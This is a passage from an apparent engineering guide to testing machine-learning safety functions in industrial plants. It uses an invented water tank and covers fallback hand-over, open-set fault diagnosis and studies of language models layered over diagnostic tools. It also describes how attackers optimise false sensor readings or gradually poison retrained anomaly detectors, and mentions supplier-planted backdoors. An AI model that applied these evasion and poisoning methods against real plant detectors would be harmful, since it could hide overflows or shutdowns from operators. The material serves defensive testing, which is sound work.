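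The test result also depends on how many attempts the search is allowed. When Erba and colleagues' search runs out of attempts, a manipulation that evades the detector may still exist. Testers can double the number of attempts and start from several different points, including replayed readings. If the detector's recall keeps falling, the earlier search stopped too soon. An optimised attack should also lower recall more than random changes of the same size. If it doesn't, the search is probably not getting useful information from the detector.

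A search for manipulated readings can fail when the attack program leaves out part of the industrial function. Each reading may appear in several overlapping windows, so a change that helps in one window can cause an alarm in another. Kravchik and Shabtai therefore built a larger model that included the windows and any values calculated from the readings, and searched through all of it at once. A search can also fail because of rounding or capping. Many searches work out which small change would reduce the error, but if the software removes that change, the error appears not to respond. Erba and colleagues' method tries out whole values instead of relying on small changes, so it is a useful second attempt.

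Finally, the tester should send the false readings through the function as installed, with its real preprocessing, averaging and threshold, and run the same attack in the process simulator. The attack succeeds only if the simulated water passes 2.60 metres before the alarm sounds. If the detector raises no alarm but the tank never overfills, the search may have found harmless readings, and the tester should repeat the search with the water level as part of its goal.

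## Testing in abnormal plant states and checking the fallback

Engineers test how a machine-learning function handles abnormal plant states, such as start-ups, by giving it accurate readings of those states from a simulator or from recordings of real events. They should also test the safeguards that limit the damage when the function mishandles such a state.

### Where to find the abnormal states

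A plant's documents cover most of the abnormal states to test. Operating procedures describe start-up, shutdown and cleaning step by step. Permits and bypass records show when technicians disabled an interlock or took an instrument out of service. Upsets appear in the alarm log as hours with far more alarms than usual, and operators can often explain what happened during those hours.

Hazard studies add dangers that have not happened yet. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) describes one at a sodium thermal-hydraulic facility that used systems-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding how each control action could become unsafe. Applied to the invented water plant's command to stop the inlet pump, the method gives four cases: the command never arrives, it arrives late, it arrives when the town needs water, or it ends too soon and the pump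 restarts. Blakely turned the flaws found at the facility into nine simulated attacks on recordings of steady running, but tests for abnormal states can be derived the same way.

Blakely described each case by the role of its instruments, such as "a pressure that should respond", so that the same case could run on a different plant. Two of the nine cases could not run on a simulated chemical process because it lacked the equipment they needed. A test report should list such cases as untested.

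The next step is to count how often each state occurs in the training data. Suppose the water plant has a year of data with two start-ups of three hours each. Those six hours are 0.07% of the year, so a model could be wrong throughout both start-ups and its average accuracy would hardly change. The SWaT recording begins with an empty plant, so it includes a start-up, but a single example can't show how much start-ups vary.

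### Answer, abstain or hand over

The test plan needs to specify the correct behaviour for each abnormal state before testing, or people will find reasons to excuse whatever the function does. The function may have to answer correctly, abstain (give no answer and tell the operator it is doing so) or hand over to the *fallback*, which is the conventional control, safe state or manual operation that takes over when the function cannot be trusted.

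| State in the invented plant | What is unusual | Anomaly detector | Pump-scheduling function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Tank fills from empty; pressures swing | Abstain for at most two hours | Hand over |
| Planned shutdown | Flows fall to zero | Answer: no alarm | Hand over |
| Change of water source (a factory's product change) | Temperature and chemistry shift | Answer: no alarm | Answer |
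| Failed pump | Less flow than usual for the same power | Answer: alarm | Hand over |
| High-level switch bypassed for maintenance | Nothing in the readings | Answer | Hand over |
| Severe frost | Demand above anything in the training data | Abstain | Hand over |
| Upset: a burst main | Outflow jumps, pressure drops | Answer: alarm | Hand over |

The bypassed switch is easy to overlook because no sensor reading changes. The pump-scheduling function can hand over only if it receives the bypass status as an input, so the tester should set a bypass on the rig and check that the signal arrives.

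The test plan needs a harmless and a dangerous version of each abnormal plant state. For example, a start-up that goes well shows whether the detector raises needless alarms, while a start-up with a jammed inlet valve shows whether another protection, such as the volume check, still works while the detector abstains. The plan should also cap the total time the detector can spend abstaining, because otherwise it could pass by abstaining whenever conditions are difficult.

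### Recognising a fault that was not in the training data

An ordinary fault classifier chooses from a fixed list, so it labels a new fault as a known one. *Open-set diagnosis* adds the answer "unknown". It is hard to decide how far a sample must be from the known states to count as unknown, especially in a plant that runs in several modes.

For example, the water plant's inlet flow is 30 cubic metres an hour with the pump on and zero with it off. The average is 15, a flow that never occurs in normal operation. A method that represents normal operation by this average would classify a half-blocked pump delivering 15 as normal.

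*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) avoids this by splitting each known state into clusters, roughly one for each operating mode. For a new sample, the method picks the most likely known state and measures the distance to that state's nearest cluster, allowing for the cluster's spread. It then compares this distance with the largest distances in the training data and labels the sample "unknown" if it is too far away.

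One study tested a method for recognising unknown faults on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. Each of 18 experiments trained the method on normal operation and 12 faults in two operating modes, then added a new fault during testing. On average, the method gave the correct answer for 98.03% of samples. It mistook 1.28% of unknown-fault samples for known states and rejected 1.12% of known samples as unknown. Six older methods rejected almost as few known samples, between 1.14% and 1.78%, but mistook more than half of the unknown ones for known states. A low rate of rejecting known samples therefore doesn't show that a method can recognise new faults.

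Li and colleagues also used a physical test rig, where the unfamiliar fault was a blocked pump or pipe. Their method was right 99.69% of the time. One older method reached 99.46%, and the other five scored below 48%.

None of the 18 experiments on the simulated plant included faults 3, 9 or 15, which look most like normal operation. The test data came from the same operating modes as the training data. A start-up passes between modes, so the method might well reject it as an unknown fault. Testers can withhold each known fault in turn, including the subtle ones, and add recordings of normal changes between modes.

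*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) deals with unknown bearing faults under changed operating conditions. Its method rejects a sample that is more than three standard deviations from the nearest known class. It also rejects a sample whose distance to the nearest class is more than 0.3 times its distance to the second nearest, because such a sample fits neither class clearly. The 0.3 threshold came from trying several values, so another plant would have to find its own.

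The choice of withheld fault can make the test easy. In *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026), a method for ultrasonic metal welding flagged every sample from a damaged tool withheld from training and classified 94% of the samples from known conditions correctly. Detection was probably easier because a broken tool differs sharply from a gradually worn one.

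### When small errors change the diagnosis

A classifier can also misidentify a fault that was in its training data. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, trained three neural networks to recognise 28 Tennessee Eastman faults. On clean data, the networks were 89% to 91% accurate. The researchers then changed all 52 readings by small amounts. The table gives the range across the three networks.

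| Largest change to any reading | Same change on the tank gauge | Accuracy with random errors | Accuracy under white-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 standard deviations | 3 mm | 0.89–0.90 | 0.50–0.61 |
| 0.06 standard deviations | 12 mm | 0.54–0.76 | 0.40–0.51 |

The attacks assume access to every sensor, which makes them a worst case for a plant with several PLCs. However, the attacker could produce them without the model itself, using a copy trained on its inputs and outputs. These attacks reduced accuracy to between 0.62 and 0.71 with the smallest change.

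The random errors matter more for abnormal states because they can occur without an attacker. An error of 12 millimetres is ordinary for a tank gauge, yet errors of that relative size on all readings made two of the three networks wrong almost half the time. Testers should therefore add realistic instrument noise to every simulated fault.

One defence, training on strong attacks, kept accuracy between 0.71 and 0.77 at every attack strength but lowered accuracy on clean data to about 0.77. Another, defensive distillation, trains a second network to imitate the softened outputs of the first. It kept accuracy above 0.80 against two common attacks, but a third attack at full strength reduced it to between 0.23 and 0.32. A tester who tried only the first two attacks would have missed this weakness.

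### Language models above diagnostic tools

Some plants may use a language model to combine a specialist classifier's answer with other evidence. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested whether this improves the diagnosis. Seven language models each diagnosed 150 simulated Tennessee Eastman runs, first from a numerical summary alone and then from the summary plus the answer of a simple statistical classifier trained on the process data.

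| Who diagnoses | Accuracy | Correct advice ignored | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.67% | – | – |
| Specialist classifier alone | 83.33% | – | – |
| Language model with the specialist's answer | 77.43% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| The same, with an instruction to weigh both sources | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| The same, with its own first answer repeated | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |

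The specialist helped the language models, but the combination was still worse than the specialist alone. Always picking the right source would have given 92.76%. Prompts that made the models more sceptical led them to accept fewer wrong answers but also to ignore more correct ones. An owner who compared the combined system only with the unaided language model would see a gain of almost 13 points and miss the 6-point loss relative to the specialist alone.

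Individual language models differed widely in how often they accepted the specialist's answer. When only the specialist was right, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted its answer 97% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. When only the language model was right, Sonnet kept its own answer 25% of the time, and Opus always did. Changing the language model can therefore switch a plant's errors from wrongly accepting the specialist's answer to wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse, so the test has to be repeated after each change.

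Kim chose a specialist that made enough mistakes to study, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other plants. The models also had to choose from six known states, so the study does not show whether they would have flagged a new fault as unknown.

A chain of language-model steps can discard the right answer at an early step. *Agentic4PDM* (2026) found that one such chain, run on bearing-fault data, dropped the true fault from its list of candidates in 290 of 906 samples. The final step then reasoned correctly about a list that no longer contained the true fault. Testers should record whether the true fault is still on the list after every step.

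### Searching a simulator for dangerous runs

A catalogue contains only the states that someone thought of. *Search-based testing*, also called falsification, is used to look for others. A program varies the conditions in a closed-loop simulator, searching for a run that breaks a written safety requirement.

Engineers write the requirement as a formula over time. For the water tank, with the level *h* in metres and time in minutes, it could be

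$$G_{[0,480]}\,(h \le 2.60)$$

where *G* means "at every moment in this period" and 2.60 metres is the latest safe level for an alarm. The *robustness score* of a run measures how close it came to breaking the requirement:

$$\rho = 2.60 - \max_{0 \le t \le 480} h(t)$$

A negative score means the run violated the requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the same calculation with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 119.6 scores about 0.4, and one that reaches 120.2 scores about −0.2.

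Suppose the tester lets two conditions vary in the tank simulator: the outflow, and the delay between the stop command and the end of the inflow. A sticking valve can lengthen that delay to as much as 30 minutes. The pump-scheduling function chooses the water level at which to send the stop command. While the pump runs, the water rises 5 millimetres a minute with an outflow of 15 cubic metres an hour, and 10 millimetres a minute with the outlet closed.

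| Run | Outflow (m³/h) | Delay (min) | Stop level chosen | Highest level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 2.30 m | 2.35 m | 0.25 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 2.30 m | 2.40 m | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 2.38 m | 2.48 m | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 2.38 m | 2.58 m | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 2.38 m | 2.63 m | −0.03 |

One search step starts from run 1, changes one condition at a time to get runs 2 and 3, and keeps run 3 because its score is lowest. Closing the outlet lowers the score because the water rises faster and the function, which had little training data for this state, sets a higher stop level. The next steps lengthen the delay until run 5 breaks the requirement.

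In run 5, the function still met its criterion of never writing a stop level above 2.40 metres, so the fault the search found is in the criterion. The limit would have to be 2.30 metres to tolerate a 30-minute delay with the outlet closed.

Guided search can find failures that random trials miss. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report results from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for guided search tools. In one benchmark, a neural network controls a steam condenser. Random sampling found no violation of the benchmark's requirement in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each, while the best guided tool found one in all ten attempts, after an average of 45.1 simulations. The *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's latest edition.

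No tool is best for every system. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model propose each new run, and it ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements. It failed on the steam condenser, though each attempt was limited to 100 simulations. On another neural-network controller it succeeded in one of ten attempts, whereas random sampling succeeded in all of them. The approach depends on meaningful signal names. With numbered inputs, a small language model needed 25.2 simulations on average to make the car exceed the speed limit, and one attempt in ten failed. When the prompt stated the requirement and named the throttle, brake and speed, it needed an average of 1.4. Plants often label signals with codes, so testers would have to translate these into descriptive names.

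Yes-or-no signals make any score-guided search difficult. The language model never broke two of the requirements on the car's gear changes, because the score stayed on fixed plateaus and did not show which direction to try. An alarm is also a yes-or-no signal, so a better score for the anomaly detector is the difference between 2.60 metres and the true level when the alarm first sounds.

A search can also keep returning to the same region. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, a tool that alternates between looking for unfamiliar behaviour in the neural network and lowering the score near promising runs.

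Some tools save time by searching for violations in a learned approximation of the simulator. Some of these violations exist only in the approximation, so *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) checks each one on the original system and uses the false ones to improve the approximation. A plant simulator is also an approximation, so engineers should confirm a dangerous simulated run by calculation or on a hardware rig.

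Detection rates measured in a simulator also may not carry over to the real plant. Blakely applied the same kinds of disturbance to the simulated chemical process and to recordings from the sodium facility, then tested 11 detectors on both, allowing 0.1% false positives. In the simulator, the classical statistical methods detected six of the seven disturbances every time. Detection rates differed on the real recordings, where neural networks had the lowest. Detectors that did well in one setting still tended to do well in the other, so a simulator can help narrow down the candidates, but their detection rates need to be measured at the plant itself.

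### Attacks that pass through several states

An attacker may reach a dangerous state more easily in several moves than in one. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) models an attacker who knows which states a system can be in and has a certain chance, in each state, of forcing a chosen action. If the attempt fails, the system does what it would have done anyway. The method calculates an *attack policy*, the attacker's best move in every state.

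In one example, an attacker wants to stop a self-driving car. The attacker's best move while the car is keeping its lane depends on how easily the attacker can fool it later, when it is slowing down or parking. This is true even if lane keeping uses none of the sensors used in those later states.

The same effect could occur in the water plant. Suppose that in normal running an attacker has a 1% chance each hour of making the pump-scheduling function choose a dangerous stop level. The attacker also has a 50% chance each hour of making the function switch to a cleaning mode with looser checks, where the chance of getting a dangerous stop level is 20% an hour. If failed attempts leave the plant where it was, the direct attack takes 100 hours on average. The route through cleaning takes

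$$\frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{1}{0.2} = 7 \text{ hours}$$

A test run only during normal operation would miss the faster route. If engineers tightened the checks in cleaning mode until the chance there fell to 0.5%, that route would take 202 hours, and the direct attack would again be the best choice.

Choi and colleagues call their paper work in progress. It assumes fixed chances of success and contains no trial on a plant or a real car. It still gives good reason to start some attack tests in each abnormal state and during transitions between states.

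### Testing the limits on what the function can write

In the SANS survey report, Hoffman recommends checking AI-generated setpoints against equipment specifications, as control systems already do with operators' entries. Help Net Security lists four more checks between the AI and the controller. The table presents them as tests for the water plant, where stop levels are normally between 2.10 and 2.30 metres.

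| Recommended check | Test | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reject values outside equipment limits | Write 2.40, 2.41, 240 and an empty value | The software turns 240 into 2.40 and accepts it |
| Cap how fast values can change | Raise the level from 2.20 to 2.40 m at once, then in 20 steps of 10 mm, one a second | The cap applies to each message, so the small steps get through in 20 seconds |
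| Flag values outside the normal range | Write 2.35 m | The warning goes to a log that nobody reads |
| Require a person to approve safety-related changes | Mix wrong proposals with correct ones | Operators approve everything, or the change takes effect when the request expires |

The limits should be in the PLC or a separate device, because if they were in the function's own software, a single fault could disable both the model and the limits. To check this, the tester bypasses the function and sends the forbidden value straight to the PLC.

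A cap on the rate of change can be dangerous if it applies in both directions. Suppose the cap is 50 millimetres an hour and the stop level is 2.40 metres. If an operator needs to return it to 2.20 metres, the cap delays the full correction by four hours. The test should therefore include an urgent reduction, which the system should accept at once.

Requiring operators to approve an AI system's proposals works only if they can judge them. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to validate AI outputs with other sensors and their own senses. In a fair test, the operators don't know which proposals are wrong, and the tester records whether they approved each one and how they checked it.

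These limits catch only values that leave the permitted range or change too fast. Blakely designed the milder disturbances to stay inside each instrument's permitted range, where a simple limit alarm cannot detect them. Plausibility checks, which compare several readings, can catch some of them.

However, a plausibility check that silently replaces a strange reading can hide evidence of an attack. *Fault Tolerance vs. Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* found that masking faults in Tennessee Eastman data kept operation stable but significantly reduced the recall of attack detection. The test should confirm that the original reading still reaches the detector and the log.

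### Switching to the fallback and back

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to plan how staff would bypass or replace a failed AI system and to include this plan in their existing safety and incident procedures. Simple mistakes in a written plan can go unnoticed, so testers should also make the function fail on the rig. They can stop the program, cut its network connection, delay its answers, or leave it running while it repeats the same output. The last case is the hardest to spot because the program still appears to be working.

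In the water plant, the fallback is the PLC's fixed stop level of 2.20 metres. Suppose the function has set the stop level at 2.38 metres and crashes with the pump running and the water at 2.33 metres. The PLC should stop the pump immediately. But if a programmer wrote the rule as "stop when the level rises past 2.20", the rule never triggers, because the water has already passed that point. With the outlet closed, the tank would overflow 67 minutes later. A test that starts the fallback with the water at 1.80 metres would not find this mistake.

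The test also needs a time limit. If the PLC waits five minutes for a missing signal before it takes over, the water can rise another 50 millimetres, and the tank's safety margin must cover that rise.

If the fallback is manual, the test should include the operators who would take over. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. An announced daytime drill with the most experienced operator is a weak test of how staff would handle a failure at night. Each shift should carry out the hand-over to manual control, using the written procedure and whatever displays would still work.

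Returning control to the function needs its own test. A detector that examines 40 minutes of readings needs 40 minutes of good data before its score is valid. The function may also send a setpoint that it calculated before the failure. Testers can restore the connection, check that the function discards old outputs, and then break the connection again two minutes later. If control returns immediately each time, a loose cable could switch the plant between the function and the fallback many times an hour. Requiring an hour of stable data and an operator's approval would prevent this.

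### Missed danger and needless shutdowns

A more sensitive trigger for the fallback catches more dangerous states but also interrupts more harmless ones. If *p* is the probability that the current state is dangerous, *L* the loss from an accident and *c* the cost of handing over, then handing over is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose an overflow costs £400,000, and switching to the fixed stop level would prevent it but costs £2,000 in staff time and less efficient pumping. The function should then hand over when the probability of an overflow reaches 0.5%. If the only fallback is to shut down the town's water supply at a cost of £100,000, that threshold rises to 25%. A cheap fallback is therefore worth building because it lets the function hand over at a much lower probability of overflow.

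Money is a crude measure when people could be hurt. Shutting down can also be dangerous, and it leads to a start-up, one of the states least covered by the model's training data. Testers should run the harmless and dangerous versions of every state in the catalogue at several thresholds, and report missed dangers and needless hand-overs together.

### When the model and its safeguard share a sensor

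Two protections reduce risk much less if the same broken instrument can make both fail. Suppose the function and its safeguard each fail in 1% of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of every 10,000 dangerous situations. If half of the function's failures are caused by a faulty tank gauge that also makes the safeguard fail, both fail in at least 1 of every 200.

Engineers look for such links by tracing every safeguard back to its instruments, power supply, controller and clock. The table shows this trace for the water plant's tank gauge.

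| Protection | Needs the tank gauge? | If the gauge sticks at 2.19 m while the tank fills |
|---|---|---|
| 2.40-metre limit on the stop level | No | Still works, but the reading never reaches the stop level |
| Fixed stop level in the PLC (the fallback) | Yes | Never stops the pump |
| Operator watching the SCADA display | Yes | Sees a safe level |
| Volume check | Yes, with the inlet flow meter | Raises an alarm because water flows in and the level stays flat |
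| High-level switch | No | Should stop the pump at 2.80 m |

Switching to the fallback does not help here, because the PLC relies on the same gauge as the function. A test that only confirmed the changeover would pass while the tank kept filling. The safe response is to stop the pump when the volume check and the gauge disagree. The tester therefore freezes the simulated gauge at 2.19 metres with the high-level switch disabled, and the plant passes only if the pump stops before the true level reaches 2.60 metres.

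## Testing for contaminated training data

The tests so far give unusual inputs to a trained model. Attacks or faults can also affect the data a model learns from. This is called *contamination*, or *poisoning* if deliberate. To measure its effect, engineers add known amounts of bad data to a copy of the training set, retrain the model on that copy and measure how much worse it performs.

### How bad records reach the training set

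A training set for an anomaly detector often starts as an export from the historian. Engineers delete the periods with known attacks or faults, and any they miss count as normal. If a leak in the invented water plant starts at 02:00 but an operator first logs it at 05:00, deleting only the readings after 05:00 leaves three hours of leaking in the training data.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes several other ways training data can be contaminated. Labels can be missing or misaligned with the readings, and carelessly merging two exports can put attack periods into the normal data. Someone with access to the historian can alter stored readings without interfering with the running plant, and a preprocessing fault can do the same by accident.

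Some plants regularly retrain their detectors on recent readings because pumps wear and demand changes. An attacker who controls a sensor at such a plant also controls part of the next training set. A supplier could also train a backdoor into the model, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that many training methods designed to tolerate bad records need the amount of contamination as a setting, but operators can rarely supply it. A test should therefore cover a range of amounts.

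### Why the detector learns to accept them

A detector trained only on data assumed to be normal treats every training record as an example of normal operation. If the records include a leak, an autoencoder learns to reproduce it, and the residual is smaller the next time a leak occurs.

A small share of bad records can have a large influence because training usually minimises the squared error. Suppose the network's average squared error is 1 on normal records and 100 on attack records. If attacks make up 1% of the data, they contribute 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the average error and the normal records contribute 0.99, so about half of the error that training minimises comes from the attacks.

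Contamination can also distort the threshold. Suppose again that 1% of the training records come from attacks, and that all of them score higher than any normal record. A threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the training scores then falls in the middle of the attack scores. The detector misses about half of the records from similar attacks, even if the model itself has learned nothing from the contamination. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) describes the same loss of detections for a related way of setting thresholds, and adds that false alarms can increase instead if the contaminating records score lower than the normal ones.

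### Running the test

Before contaminating the training data, testers set aside a clean test set and restrict who can change it. They check the test set against maintenance logs and readings from second instruments. They also keep each event entirely in either the training data or the test set, because assigning individual seconds at random could put one second of an attack in the training data and the next in the test set.

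The amounts of contamination to test depend on how much data the detector learns from. One unnoticed 80-minute overflow makes up 0.015% of a year's readings but 0.8% of a week's. A detector that retrains each week on only the latest week's data is therefore far more exposed to a single missed event. For the invented plant, sensible amounts would be 0, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Some copies of the training set should contain unbroken stretches of attack data, because a missed incident leaves a continuous stretch rather than scattered seconds.

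The tester retrains the model on each copy with several random seeds, then recalibrates it as the plant would. If the plant sets its threshold from the same export, the tester must include the contaminated records in that calculation too. A second run with clean calibration data shows whether the damage lies in the model or in the threshold.

A graph plots the time of the first alarm against the amount of contamination. The most useful point is where the curve crosses the 40-minute limit for the tank. Bhargava argues in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* that risk analysis needs an estimate of the fewest poisoned samples with which an attacker could expect to succeed. If the invented detector failed at 0.5%, one missed overflow would spoil weekly retraining but not a model trained on a full year of data. A separate curve for attacks that differ from the injected ones shows whether contamination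 also weakens detection of those attacks.

Any defence needs the same test, including the run with no contamination. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee warn in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection* that some robust training methods overcompensate and raise more false alarms when the training data is clean. Masakuna and colleagues instead clean the data before training. They train an autoencoder briefly, track how its reproduction of each record changes, and delete the records whose changes are unusual. Over ten datasets and eight models, this raised F1 by an average of 11.2%. However, the method treats rare records as harmful, so in a plant with two start-ups a year, it might delete the records of both. An engineer should therefore check what it removes.

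### Eleven detectors on SWaT

Ozbek and colleagues' study, published in August, compares 11 detectors on data from the SWaT water-treatment test bed. The researchers contaminated the training data in three ways:

- *Random injection* adds randomly chosen attack records to the normal ones.
- *Similarity-targeted injection* adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- *Feature noise* adds small random errors to some of the normal records.

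The amounts were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set, which gives twelve conditions. The researchers ran each condition with three random seeds, chose every threshold on clean validation data and measured the results on clean test data. In the table, the largest loss is the loss in the worst of the twelve conditions.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Largest loss | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
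| LSTM-AE | Error in reproducing 30 successive records | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.44 |
| LOF | How sparse the data is around a record, compared with its neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.22 |
| ABOD | Spread of the angles to nearby training records | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.20 |
| AE | Error in reproducing one record | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.57 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.20 |
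| SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Error after reducing each record to a few main patterns | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| HBOS | How rare each reading is on its own | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.76 |
| CBLOF | Distance to a large cluster of normal records | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.57 |
| IForest | How quickly random splits isolate a record | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.73 |
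| MCD | Distance from an average that leaves out extreme records | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.60 |

LSTM-AE was the best detector on clean data, but with 1% random injection its F1 fell from 0.881 to about 0.440. Under the same injection, LOF's F1 fell to 0.398, KNN's to 0.335 and ABOD's to 0.305. PCA's F1 fell by at most 0.045 in any condition. In their worst conditions, LOF, ABOD and KNN scored about the same as a detector that always raises an alarm, which would score 0.217 on this data.

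IForest performed no worse when its training data was contaminated, but even with clean data it missed 42% of attack moments, compared with 31% for PCA and 20% for LSTM-AE. An owner who is confident in the training data might reasonably prefer LSTM-AE.

Feature noise did little harm, but it was mild. It was typically 0.15 standard deviations, or 30 millimetres on the invented tank gauge, and it affected at most a tenth of the records. The result is weak evidence of how much harm a gauge would do if it read 150 millimetres too high for a month.

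Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm than random injection at low amounts, but at 10% it severely damaged several detectors that rely on distance or density. The weaker effect at low amounts doesn't mean that a careful attacker is less dangerous than random contamination, because the average record can be a poor guide to what looks normal in a plant that switches between operating modes. Ozbek and colleagues describe similarity targeting as a repeatable rule of thumb, not a worst case.

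### Why 1% ruined some detectors and barely touched PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few patterns in which the readings vary together most. In this study it kept enough patterns to account for 90% of the variation. All the records jointly determine these patterns, so 1% of them can shift the result only a little, and PCA can't fit a small group of records separately.

KNN, by contrast, needs only five nearby training records to accept a new one as normal. Ozbek and colleagues fitted it to a sample of 50,000 records. With 1% injection, about 500 of those would be attack records, an average of more than a dozen per attack. The random split makes this worse, because an injected record can come from the same attack as a test record and be only seconds away from it. In a plant, one mislabelled incident would mainly hide similar incidents, so KNN's loss here may be larger than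 it would be in most plants.

Masakuna and colleagues note that large neural networks such as LSTM-AE easily memorise the anomalies in their training data. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because AE is also a neural network and it declined gradually, reaching its lowest F1 at 10%. LSTM-AE's sudden drop may also come from how the researchers built the test sequences. They added individual attack records to the end of the normal data and then cut everything into windows of 30, so many contaminated windows would have combined moments that never followed one another. A network that learns to reproduce such windows may reproduce almost anything. Repeating the test with unbroken stretches of attack data would test this explanation.

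The study also covers only one dataset, and the researchers tuned some detectors far more than others. They chose the final versions of AE and LSTM-AE partly for their F1 under 10% similarity-targeted injection, which may have inflated both models' scores in that test. They also set every threshold with clean data that included labelled attacks, which few plants have. A plant that sets its thresholds with contaminated data could get worse detection results.

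Ozbek and colleagues say the data for the ten detectors other than LSTM-AE combines SWaT's normal and attack files and has 449,919 records, 12.14% of them attacks. But *SRLR* (2025) gives the same two figures for the attack recording alone. If the data came only from that recording, these detectors learned normal operation from the periods between attacks, when the plant may still have been recovering.

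Finally, the study includes no optimised attack, in which someone designs the bad records to do the most harm. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors. PCA's good result therefore supports using it where accidental contamination is the main concern, but not where an attacker can write to the training data.

The general pattern seen in water treatment also appears in machine-sound monitoring, where *Serial-OE* (2025) reports that every method it compared got worse as contamination increased.

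### A detector that seemed to resist poisoning

A plant that retrains its detector can leave out any readings that raised an alarm. An attacker can get around this by changing the readings gradually. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested this attack on an autoencoder. As in their work on hiding attacks, the attacker knows everything about the detector, and the controller receives the same false readings as the detector.

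The simpler of their two methods, *interpolation*, moves step by step from normal readings to the false ones the attacker eventually wants to use. It first tries readings halfway between the two. If these would raise an alarm, it takes a smaller step. Otherwise, it adds them to the training data, and the retrained detector tolerates a slightly larger change next time. The other method, *back-gradient optimisation*, works backwards through the training process to calculate which change to the poisoned readings would most reduce the detector's error on the planned attack.

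Neither method could hide any of the ten relevant SWaT attacks at full size. When the researchers reduced the attacks, four went undetected, at sizes between 35% and 55% of the sensor's normal range. One of the four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold, and halving the threshold stopped it. Adding two related signals to the model stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors were more robust to poisoning than those used for malware or images.

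*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) retested seven of the ten attacks and reached nearly the opposite result. Interpolation hid all seven from a detector that examined two records at a time, and six from detectors that examined 10, 20 or 30. In attack 36, the attacker reports a falsely low tank level so that the tank overflows. A four-signal model had resisted even a reduced version of this attack in 2020, but in 2021 one poisoned sample was enough to hide the attack from a model with the same signals, window length and threshold.

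The two search methods had hardly changed, but the set-up had.

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attacks | SWaT's attack recording | Recreated on SWaT's normal readings |
| True readings during the attack | Unknown | Known |
| Where the search started | Close to the attack's false readings | Normal readings |
| Size of the false change | Often far outside the normal range | At most the width of the normal range |

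The second and third rows may matter most. SWaT's attack recording contains the false sensor values but not the true ones, so in 2020 the researchers lacked information that a real attacker would have. But some of the recreated attacks were less extreme than the originals, so the later success does not prove that the originals could have stayed hidden. The researchers did not test the changes one at a time, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain.

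A failed early attempt to poison a detector is weak evidence that the detector is safe. The test report should list anything a real attacker would know that the test attacker did not, and say whether the attack worked on an easier case. Testers should repeat a failed attack from a different starting point before anyone relies on the result.

### Poisoning a process that responds

Recorded data can also make poisoning look too easy, because the recorded plant doesn't react to false readings. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues therefore poisoned a detector on a running simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant (*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, 2022). In one attack, a flow sensor reads too high for almost three hours, so the controller closes a valve and liquid builds up behind it. When the reading returns to normal, the valve opens, and the liquid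 floods the next vessel and forces a shutdown.

The false readings used as poison also disturbed the process and could shut the plant down before the planned attack. Poisoning therefore required training one model to predict how the other readings would respond and another to predict shutdowns. Back-gradient optimisation was too erratic to use, but interpolation succeeded in all four attacks tested. Before poisoning, the detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack. After 4 to 11 poisoned samples, it raised none in three of the attacks. In the fourth, the remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to give useful warning.

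This attacker had complete knowledge of the detector. In separate tests on artificial signals with 70 combinations of settings, poisoned data designed for an autoencoder never hid an attack from a convolutional network, although it reduced that network's error on the attack.

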